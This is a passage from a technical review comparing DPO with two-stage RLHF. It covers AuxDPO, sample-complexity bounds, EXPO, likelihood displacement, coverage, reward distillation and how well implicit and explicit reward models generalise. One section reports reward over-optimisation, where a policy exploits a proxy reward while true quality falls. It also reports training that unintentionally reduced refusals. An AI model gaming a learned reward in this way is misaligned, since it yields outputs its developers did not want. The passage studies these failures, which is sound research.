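The paper's fix, AuxDPO, adds to the loss information that the policy cannot express. It relies on RLHF also ignoring part of the true reward. When θ is near 0, a small change in it moves probability between D and E and leaves F's probability almost unchanged. Adding the same bonus to the rewards of D and E therefore does not lead RLHF to change θ, but DPO tries to fit the bonus, which distorts its solution.

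AuxDPO gives each response in the training data an adjustable number δ to absorb the part of the reward that RLHF would ignore:

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) + δ⁺ − r̂(x, y⁻) − δ⁻ ) + λ ‖ average of δ × ∇ log π_ref(y | x) ‖²

The second term keeps the δ values from absorbing anything that RLHF would act on, and λ sets how strictly it does this. In the example, this term forces D and E to have the same δ. The true rewards 2, 3 and 1 then split into δ values of 2.5, 2.5 and 1, plus implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. So θ is −0.5 for any mix of pairs, and the average true reward is 2.20. This is better than DPO with either dataset but worse than RLHF, whose θ is −1. AuxDPO differs from RLHF because it relies on an approximation that holds near the reference model. The paper proves that the two solutions converge as β grows, but developers commonly use β = 0.1, where the proof gives little assurance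 that they are close.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. In one set, the models were trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on how often they scored the chosen response above the rejected one in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Relative to the base model, DPO changed accuracy by +14.3%, +14.1% and −8.2%, respectively, and AuxDPO by +32.4%, +43.3% and +18.4%. When generating answers to MMLU-Pro exam questions, the Llama 8B model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO.

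AuxDPO did not perform best in every test. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, had a larger gain in preference accuracy (14.6% against 12.5%) when the 1B model moved from UltraFeedback to MMLU-Pro. The main comparisons are with DPO and two of its variants, so they support AuxDPO as an improvement on DPO but do not test the theoretical claim that it recovers the policy of two-stage RLHF.

### How many comparisons each route needs

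Even if both classes contain the right answer, one route may need more data to find it. Shi and colleagues first describe a case where both routes need the same number of comparisons. In this case, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the whole response and the policy's log-probabilities use the same features, so both routes estimate the same weights.

They then construct a case where the two routes differ. Every response has two tokens, and each token has a list of d features. The first token's contribution to the true reward depends on only k of its features, where k is much smaller than d. The second token's contribution is a single entry in its own feature list, but that entry also depends on many features of the first token.

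The reward model scores both tokens together. It can compute the second token's contribution directly, so its weights for the first token have only k nonzero entries. The policy must choose the first token before the second is generated. To choose well, it must account for the second token's contribution in its weights for the first token, so those weights involve many more of the d features. An estimator designed for sparse weights can therefore help the reward model but not the policy.

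Shi and colleagues prove the rates below for n preference pairs, shown here without constants and minor terms. The reward error is the average squared error in the reward margins, and the policy shortfall is how far the policy scores below the optimal policy.

| Route and estimator | Reward error | Policy shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, at most k nonzero weights | at most k log d / n | at most √(d k log d / n) |
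| RLHF, penalty on the total size of the weights | at most √(k log d / n) | at most √d × (k log d / n)^¼ |
| DPO, ordinary maximum likelihood | at most d / n | at most d / √n |
| DPO, any estimator | at least d / n | at least d² / n |

Suppose d is 1,000 and k is 10. The lower bound on DPO's error holds only when n is at least on the order of d² log d, or about 7 million pairs. At 10 million pairs, ignoring constants, DPO's reward error is about 0.0001 and the first RLHF estimator's is 0.000007, 14 times smaller. But to find the best 10 features out of 1,000, the first estimator may have to consider about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. The second estimator is practical to compute, but its error is guaranteed only to be at most 0.0026, which is larger than DPO's. So at sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO holds, only the impractical estimator has a proven advantage. That advantage is smaller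 in the final policy, where its shortfall is at most 0.083 and DPO's is at least 0.1.

The proof also assumes that features and weights are bounded and that the comparisons cover all feature directions about equally well. It requires every training response to consist of the same token twice, and the reference model's second token to be independent of the first. Both learners are also given the correct weights for the second token. The theorems do not directly extend to responses of three or more tokens.

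Shi and colleagues concede two fair objections, that their parameterisation is specific and that their estimators are tailored to the task. Developers normally train reward models with a loss that isn't designed to find a small set of nonzero weights. To defend the assumption that few weights matter, Shi and colleagues cite a study in which a reward model with a frozen backbone needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of its final-layer weights. They also argue that the reason behind their result is general, because any policy has to learn the value of possible continuations as well as the reward.

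Their data-efficiency experiment doesn't use the tailored estimators. They trained GPT-2 large on between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit model did better than the DPO model at judging both which response was better overall and which was safer. This supports the claim that explicit reward models can learn from fewer pairs, at least at this scale, but it doesn't establish that sparsity is the reason.

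### Whether the shared optimum is the right target

Hu and colleagues object to the policy that DPO reaches even when training succeeds. They prefer a policy whose probabilities match people's preferences directly. If people choose one response over another two times in three, the policy should produce the first twice as often as the second. For instance, such a policy might give three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

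Hu and colleagues' first complaint concerns prompts on which the reference model already matches the target. Ideally, training would leave the policy unchanged on these prompts and improve it on the others. But when the policy equals the reference model, every implicit reward is 0, which implies that people are indifferent between all responses. Because people do have preferences, the DPO loss falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. At β = 1, for example, DPO changes response probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the labelled responses, any loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model already matches the target if it improves the policy on the others.

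The second complaint is about β. As β approaches zero, DPO puts all the probability on the single most preferred response, rather than bringing the policy closer to the target. No loss in the family can move the policy smoothly from the reference model to the target.

Both faults also occur without an implicit reward. RLHF with the true reward has the same optimal policy, so at β = 1 it also produces probabilities of 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022, and as β approaches zero it also selects only the best response. Hu and colleagues' objection is therefore to the KL-penalised objective itself. Whether they are right depends on the use. A developer who wants varied text may prefer the target, but one who wants the best answer to a factual question has no reason to produce the worst response 10% of the time.

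Their alternative, EXPO, has two versions. The first minimises

−log σ( log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) ) + λ · KL( π_ref ‖ π ).

The first term is lowest when the policy's relative probabilities match people's preferences. The second, weighted by λ, pulls the policy towards the reference model and can also use prompts without preference labels. If the reference model already matches the target, it minimises both terms, so training doesn't change it. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss with log π(y | x) as the reward. EXPO therefore removes the reference model from the implicit reward, not the implicit reward itself, although the paper's subtitle says that there is no need for an implicit reward model.

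The second version minimises the squared difference between the policy's predicted preference for the chosen response, π(y⁺ | x) / ( π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x) ), and a weighted average of the reference model's prediction and 1. Hu and colleagues prove that both versions preserve a good reference policy and move smoothly between the reference model and the target.

In a simulation with the target above and a reference model that gave the three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, EXPO reached the target when λ was very small, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response. Tests on language models gave more mixed results. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and compared its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The second version of EXPO won 14.64% of the comparisons and DPO won 14.62%. After a correction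 for the judge's preference for longer answers, the win rates were 20.32% for EXPO and 16.71% for DPO. On a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, a smaller model trained with EXPO gave somewhat more varied responses than one trained with DPO, as the theory predicts.

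## What does the implicit reward say about responses missing from the data?

The proofs that DPO and RLHF agree assume that there are enough comparisons to determine every preference probability. A real dataset often compares only two of the possible responses to a prompt. The DPO loss includes only the probabilities of those two, but training also changes the probabilities of all the other responses, and therefore their implicit rewards.

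### A response that nobody compared

Take three responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Labellers compare A with B many times and choose A 80% of the time, but they never see C. The average loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by log 4, or 1.39. At β = 0.1, A must therefore become 4¹⁰ times as probable as B, which is about a million. The loss requires nothing else, so C can have almost any probability:

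| Probability of C | Probability of A | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B | Implicit reward of C | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 0.09 | −1.29 | −1.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.07 | −1.32 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.37 | −1.76 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

When the policy gives C 99% of the probability, C also has the highest implicit reward, although no labeller has read it. A's implicit reward is negative, even though labellers prefer A. This policy would be right if C's true reward were 0.53 higher than A's, but the comparisons contain no evidence about whether it is.

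Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the loss can have infinitely many minima that give probability to responses outside the data. In their smallest example, one label favours the first response and another favours the second. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the two fits these labels no better than one that always gives a third response.

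An explicit reward model trained on A and B gives C the score u · h(x, C). This is also a guess, because the loss constrains only the difference between A's score and B's. But it depends on C's hidden representation, and therefore on what C has in common with the responses labellers compared. The scores also don't have to sum to a fixed total, so A's and B's scores can both fall without C's rising.

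The explicit model's guess about C can be badly wrong. Suppose it scores A at 1.39 and B at 0. If it scores C at 0.5, the best policy at β = 0.1 produces C only 0.007% of the time. If it overrates C at 2, the best policy produces C 99.6% of the time, as bad as the worst case under DPO. The developer can at least score C and notice the mistake before training a policy.

Training a language model on responses A and B also changes the probability of C, a response missing from the data, because the same weights determine all three probabilities. Multiple policies fit the data equally well under the DPO loss, so the network and the training procedure determine which one DPO produces.

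### When one response always wins

In the example, the margin between A and B has a finite target because A wins 80% of the comparisons. If A won all of them, there would be no finite target, because the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.000045 at a margin of 10. At β = 1, those margins make A 148 and 22,000 times as probable as B. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 5 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10⁴³. As the margin grows, B's probability approaches zero. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that β can slow this decline but cannot change its limit.

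A dataset with one label per pair makes people look unanimous, though they seldom are. Fisch and colleagues analyse a dataset in which every response appears only once, either as chosen or as rejected, and a policy with a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero and the chosen ones keep some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses that are not in the data. They concede that the setting is simplistic, but argue that it resembles practice, where a policy may have billions of parameters and far fewer preference pairs.

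This observation goes back to the 2023 paper in which Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), they argued that removing the learned reward also removes an important source of regularisation, so DPO can converge to a policy that always gives the same answer.

An explicit reward model minimises the same loss, and its margins would also grow for ever if it could fit the data perfectly, but in practice it underfits. Developers also stop training early and often clip or normalise the scores. Suppose training stops when A leads B by 3, which predicts that people choose A 95% of the time. The reward is then fixed during reinforcement learning, and β determines how far the policy moves. The odds of A against B grow by a factor of 20 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 3. In DPO,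 the reward keeps growing as the policy moves, so the KL penalty never has a fixed reward to balance. Developers can also stop DPO early, but Fisch and colleagues note that they must then choose between underfitting some pairs and letting others degenerate.

IPO gives the margin a finite target. It replaces the unbounded reward with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed policy, which Hu and colleagues take to be the reference model. This reward always lies between 0 and 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts it with DPO's implicit reward, which can grow large enough to overwhelm the KL penalty. The IPO loss on a pair is

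( log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) − 1 / (2τ) )²,

where τ has the role of β. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so A should become 148 times as probable as B when it wins every comparison. When A wins 80% of them, the loss averages a target of 5 with one of −5, and the best log ratio is 3. A then becomes only 20 times as probable as B, instead of a million times.

A finite target has drawbacks. When each pair has one label, every pair has the same target. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), which uses an explicit reward model to adjust DPO, using the same target strengthens training on pairs whose responses differ little in quality and weakens it on pairs where one response is much better.

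More oddly, Fisch and colleagues found that IPO can shrink the reward gap between two responses when it gets more evidence for their order. Suppose labellers prefer response B to A and C to B. IPO then places C's implicit reward two target margins above A's. If labellers also prefer C to A, the gap shrinks to one and a third margins.

IPO also leaves C undetermined. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO's loss controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but does not keep either probability close to its value under the reference model.

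### How a chosen response loses probability

When C takes 99% of the probability, A falls from 0.4 to 0.01 while its margin over B grows. By 2024, several groups had seen chosen responses lose probability in real DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied where the lost probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are substantially worse.

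Their explanation starts with one-token answers. A token's score is the inner product of the hidden representation with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's row minus the rejected token's row. If the two tokens are similar, most of what their rows share cancels in the subtraction, and the difference may point more strongly towards a third token's row than towards the chosen token's.

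To illustrate, give "No" the row (2, 1), "Never" the row (2, 0) and "Yes" the row (−2, 2), and train a model to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference between their rows is (0, 1). Moving the hidden representation by one unit in that direction adds 1 to the score of "No", 0 to the score of "Never" and 2 to the score of "Yes". If the rows stay fixed, a movement of three units has this effect:

| | Before | After |
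|---|---|---|
| Probability of "No" | 0.85 | 0.297 |
| Probability of "Never" | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.702 |
| "No" divided by "Never" | 17 | 341 |

The model has learned the preference, since "No" now beats "Never" by a much wider margin. But it usually answers "Yes".

Razin and colleagues produced the same reversal in real models. They took prompts from the Persona dataset, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" reduced the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" gained. The displacement was harmless in other cases, such as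 when training the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 but the tokens that gained were variants such as a lower-case "yes". Displacement also occurred with IPO and without prior supervised fine-tuning. Researchers had previously attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses or interference between examples, but the one-prompt experiments show that none of these is necessary.

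For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the hidden representations that the model computes before each token of the chosen response, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. A high score indicates that the model represents the two responses similarly. Researchers tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen responses lost the most probability in the groups with the highest scores and gained probability in those with the lowest. Similar wording, which earlier work had suggested as the cause, did not predict the losses.

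The score also rises when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because hidden representations of different responses tend to point in similar directions and a longer response adds more of them. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted the score for length before using it to filter data.

Their most worrying result is that training intended solely to increase refusals reduced them. They gave Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse. Each model wrote two responses to each request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. Since both models already refused most of the time, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on these pairs reduced Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training requests, with similar drops on held-out ones.

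Razin and colleagues prevented the drop, and raised refusal rates, by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one compliant answer. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more, so filtering meant discarding most of the data.

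The policy does not always get worse when the chosen responses lose probability. Rafailov and colleagues repeat an argument that some loss is inevitable when developers have fine-tuned the reference model on those responses. Their average log ratio is then roughly −KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which starts at zero and must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, quality improved at first as the chosen responses lost probability, and worsened only later. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) dispute the argument's premise in *The Importance of Online Data*, because both responses in a pair commonly come from the reference model, so the chosen ones alone are not typical of it. But they agree that a good policy may need to move probability away from both responses if neither is the best available.

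Later studies clarify when displacement occurs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response, and others with similar meanings, more likely. Accumulated updates from many pairs interfered with one another, which could make the chosen response less likely. This is consistent with the one-prompt experiments, because a response can become more likely in the first step and less likely over many. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that pattern. The chosen response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout.

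The problem remains open. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with other measures of the distance between policies. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

With an explicit reward model, researchers can watch over-optimisation directly, because the learned reward rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for new human judgements. They used one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled the preference pairs for training a second reward model, the proxy, and they then optimised against the proxy and recorded the gold score. The gold score first rose and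 then declined. With reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R(d) = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The constants a and b varied smoothly with the size of the proxy. The curve peaks at d = exp(a / b − 1), and optimising past that distance from the reference model lowers true quality.

A DPO policy can get worse as it is optimised further, even though DPO has no proxy for it to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss, at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the results against the summaries in the dataset. With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a weak KL penalty, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of one pass through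 the data.

The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for explicit models also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well, which weakens the case for a shared law. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO, and showed little or no decline with the largest model.

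Over-optimisation may look similar in RLHF and DPO but have different causes. In RLHF, the policy can find new responses that the reward model overrates. DPO never scores new responses during training, and Rafailov and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to its loss, which does not fully constrain the probabilities of unseen responses. To isolate this effect, they trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two sequences of actions in an artificial environment. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, even though the network had first learned to imitate the preferred sequence.

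Simple features of the data can determine how the policy changes during training. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward, and found the strongest relationship in the smaller models and under tight KL limits. Penalising length during training changed the win-rate curve but did not stop the win rate from declining. Developers could not detect this decline from the training loss, which was not strongly related to the win rate.

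*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same rise and fall for both routes. It adds that earlier researchers often took the learned reward as given, without examining how far a particular set of preference data can safely move a policy.

### What coverage guarantees

Song and colleagues approached that question through coverage, which concerns how far the training data include the responses a policy might produce. They assume that either route learns the reward accurately on responses from the reference model, with an average squared error of ε. The policy then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

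C × √ε,

where C is the largest factor by which a policy can raise any response's probability above its reference probability. The two routes differ in which policies count towards C. For DPO, every policy counts, a condition called global coverage. If the reference model gives some response a probability of 10⁻³⁰, a policy that always chooses it makes C equal to 10³⁰, and the guarantee is useless. For RLHF, only policies near the reference model count. If the learned rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the final policy is at most 2R / β.

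DPO needs the stronger condition. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third a probability of zero, and the first two both have a true reward of 0. The optimal policy is then the reference model. If DPO underestimates both rewards by only 0.01, then at β = 0.1 each of the two probabilities falls to 0.452, and the remaining 0.095 goes to the third response. This makes the KL divergence infinite, so the policy's score is minus infinity. RLHF samples from the policy as it trains, so its KL penalty would apply to the third response and suppress it, whereas DPO applies its penalty only to responses in the data.

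RLHF's advantage depends on bounded rewards, which developers can enforce by clipping scores. Even when the KL divergence is low, the probability of a single response can change greatly. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and a response that the policy produces half the time could still be over 10¹⁷ times as probable as under the reference model. The guarantee for RLHF is never worse than DPO's, but at common settings it may be too weak to be informative.

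Preference data cannot cover every possible response, but a model that generalises doesn't need full coverage. Consider responses K, L and M with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, and equal reference probabilities. (Song and colleagues print the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make K the best response.) Labellers compare only K and L. If the policy's log-probabilities are weighted sums of the features, putting L's 4.5 above K's also puts M's 4.5 above L's. At β = 1, DPO reaches the optimal policy, which gives M a probability of 98.9%. It does so through likelihood displacement, reducing L from 33.3% to 1.1% even though L won nearly every comparison.

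Song and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, where the pairs covered only the first 50 responses. DPO and reinforcement learning both found the best response, even though it was outside those 50. They then gave each of 500 responses its own independent parameter. In this setup, DPO increased the average probability of the responses outside the data, although it had learned nothing about which of them were good. A language model lies somewhere between these cases. Its shared features can help, as with M, or mislead, as when training on "No" and "Never" promotes "Yes".

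Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh responses from the policy. These responses need no labels or reward model. In the example with A, B and C, the result with a very weak penalty would be the policy closest to the reference model among those with the right ratio of A to B. That policy gives A a probability of two thirds and C one third. The penalty rules out the extreme solutions, but C, which nobody has judged, gets the same implicit reward (0.05) as A, which labellers prefer.

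In a summarisation test with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 30.7%. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's, so controlling the KL divergence doesn't explain the whole difference. They suggest that the learned reward may also generalise better.

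### Distilling an explicit reward into the policy

Fisch and colleagues bring the explicit reward model back without reinforcement learning. They train it on the preference pairs and then train the policy so that its implicit reward margins match the explicit ones. The loss on two responses is

( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − r̂(x, y₁) + r̂(x, y₂) )²,

where r is the explicit reward and r̂ the implicit one. The partition function cancels, as in DPO. Every target is finite because the explicit model gives every response a finite score, so no margin has to grow for ever. This step needs no preference labels, so developers can use any pair of responses that the explicit model can score.

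Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation reaches the same policy as RLHF with the same explicit reward model if the pairs include every possible response. But if developers reuse only the original preference pairs, which Fisch and colleagues consider the natural choice, the loss still has no term for C. Distillation sets C's probability only if C appears in some pair, and that probability is then only as good as the explicit model's score for C.

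The paper also proposes training several reward models and seeking a policy that does well under even the least favourable one, to guard against a mistaken reward model. In practice this adds a penalty on KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which discourages the policy from assigning very low probability to responses that the reference model would give. Adding a very weak version of this penalty to DPO would leave C at its reference probability of 0.2, so its implicit reward would be 0.

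Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summarisation data that they deliberately biased by length. They relabelled the data with an "oracle" reward model, which tended to score longer summaries higher, and built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. When it was preferred half the time or less, every distilled policy earned a higher oracle reward than DPO and IPO. Distilling several reward models generally worked best, probably because some of them were trained on pairs with the opposite bias. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. DPO with only a KL penalty added did not match distillation, so the explicit reward accounts for much of the gain.

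The oracle was itself an explicit reward model, so it may have favoured policies trained with explicit reward models. The advantage was small on a dataset of helpful dialogues without the artificial bias, where a separate language model was the judge. The version with several reward models won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

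## How well does each kind of model rank responses it has not seen?

Both kinds of reward model must estimate rewards for responses outside the training data, and theory alone doesn't show which kind is more accurate on real text. Lin and colleagues ran the first systematic test, training both kinds from the same language models on the same preference pairs.

### A comparison with matched training data

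Lin and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned base models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, each on one of three datasets. HH-RLHF has 115,000 pairs of responses from conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and people chose the better response in each pair. UltraFeedback has 340,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4. Arena has 22,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

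They then measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, the other five were HH-RLHF, Arena, Nectar (a second chat dataset), WebGPT (long answers to questions), and the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. Both the prompts and the responses in these five datasets come from new sources, so the tests on them mix prompt shift with response shift.

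After a search over training settings, Lin and colleagues trained the explicit models for one pass through the data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. They trained the implicit models for two passes at 10⁻⁶, with β = 0.03. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over three random seeds.

| Base model | Training set | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
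|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma 2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma 7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral 7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
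| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
| Average | | 76.7 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 66.3 |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither kind of model had an advantage. The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, or 14 out of 27 if each combination of base model, training set and seed counts once. On the other datasets, it won over 90% of the comparisons and had the higher average in all nine rows of the results table. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower than the explicit model's on average, and 7% lower at most.

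Moving to unfamiliar datasets reduced accuracy more than the choice of model did. Explicit models lost about 10 percentage points and implicit models lost about 13. Accuracy on familiar pairs did not reliably predict which model would do better elsewhere. When trained on HH-RLHF, Gemma 7B was 3.6 points more accurate as an implicit model than as an explicit one on that dataset, but 2 points less accurate on the others. Some of the differences are smaller than the standard deviation across seeds. For Gemma 7B trained on Arena, the difference was one point, and the standard deviation was 1.4 points for the implicit model and 3.1 for the explicit one.

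Lin and colleagues also report Gemma 2B's results separately for each test set. The explicit model was more accurate in 11 of the 15 pairings of a training set with a different test set. But after training on Arena, the implicit model was ahead by about a point on UltraFeedback and Nectar, which also consist largely of chat. It trailed most when trained on HH-RLHF and tested on Nectar, with 64.0% accuracy against 68.9%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit model performs worst when the shift between training and test data is heavy. But the implicit model trained on HH-RLHF dialogues was 1.3 points more accurate than the explicit model at judging summaries, a quite different task.

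Lin and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemma 2B to separate prompt shift from response shift. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, with labels from the same group of people. For response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but had two versions of Llama 3 8B, one before and one after iterative DPO, write new responses for GPT-4 to label. The explicit model did better under both types of shift.

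The study has two main limits. First, Lin and colleagues chose the training settings by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and used them for every other dataset, but those settings may not be best under distribution shift. In the settings search with Gemma 7B, accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% for explicit models and from 78.1% to 80.5% for implicit ones, so the choice of settings can matter almost as much as the average gap under shift. Second, the implicit models made a second pass through the training data, which could have made them overfit.

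The gap may also be different for much larger models. On unfamiliar datasets, it averaged 3.7 points for Gemma 2B but only 1.4 for Gemma 7B, although two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend. All the data were in English, and none of the training sets was about mathematics or code. Lin and colleagues did not test what causes the gap, a question that Razin and colleagues took up the following year.

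### Labelling new training data

A three-point gap could be too small to matter in practice, so Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of model in iterative DPO. In this method, a reward model labels new responses from the policy, and DPO then trains the policy on those labels.

They first trained Gemma 2B with DPO on UltraFeedback and used the resulting policy, together with its reference model, as the implicit reward model. They trained a separate explicit reward model on the same data. In each of two rounds, the current policy wrote eight responses to every prompt in a new set. The reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses of a new preference pair. The reward model stayed the same in both rounds, while the policy and therefore its responses changed.

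Lin and colleagues compared the policies with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, correcting for length:

| Reward model that labels the pairs | Before training | After DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

Both reward models improved the policy, so the implicit reward carried useful information about responses the policy had not seen in its first round of training. But the explicit model's labels added 3.8 points to the win rate after DPO, compared with only 1.0 for the implicit model's labels. The procedure may magnify differences between reward models because it uses only the highest and lowest of eight scores. If a model greatly overrates one bad response, that response becomes the chosen one, however well the model ranks the other seven. The size of the difference is uncertain because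 the experiment used one small base model and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

### Scores on public benchmarks

Public benchmarks cover many more models than Lin and colleagues could train. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, tested over 80 reward models on 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response. Four sections cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). A fifth, which counts half as much, averages accuracy on four older preference datasets. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

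| Model | Kind | Overall | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Explicit | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 79.3 | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
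| Zephyr-7B-β | Implicit | 71.8 | 95.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 77.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Implicit | 69.8 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |

The best explicit models lead overall, but the ranking changes from one section to another. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a DPO model, beat the explicit model Starling-RM-34B by 13 points on difficult chat, where the worse response often answers a slightly different question in a similar style. The largest and most consistent gap is on the older datasets, where the DPO models in the table score close to or below chance. Training data explain part of this gap, because some explicit models had been trained on other pairs from the same datasets, but the Starling models also did well without that training.

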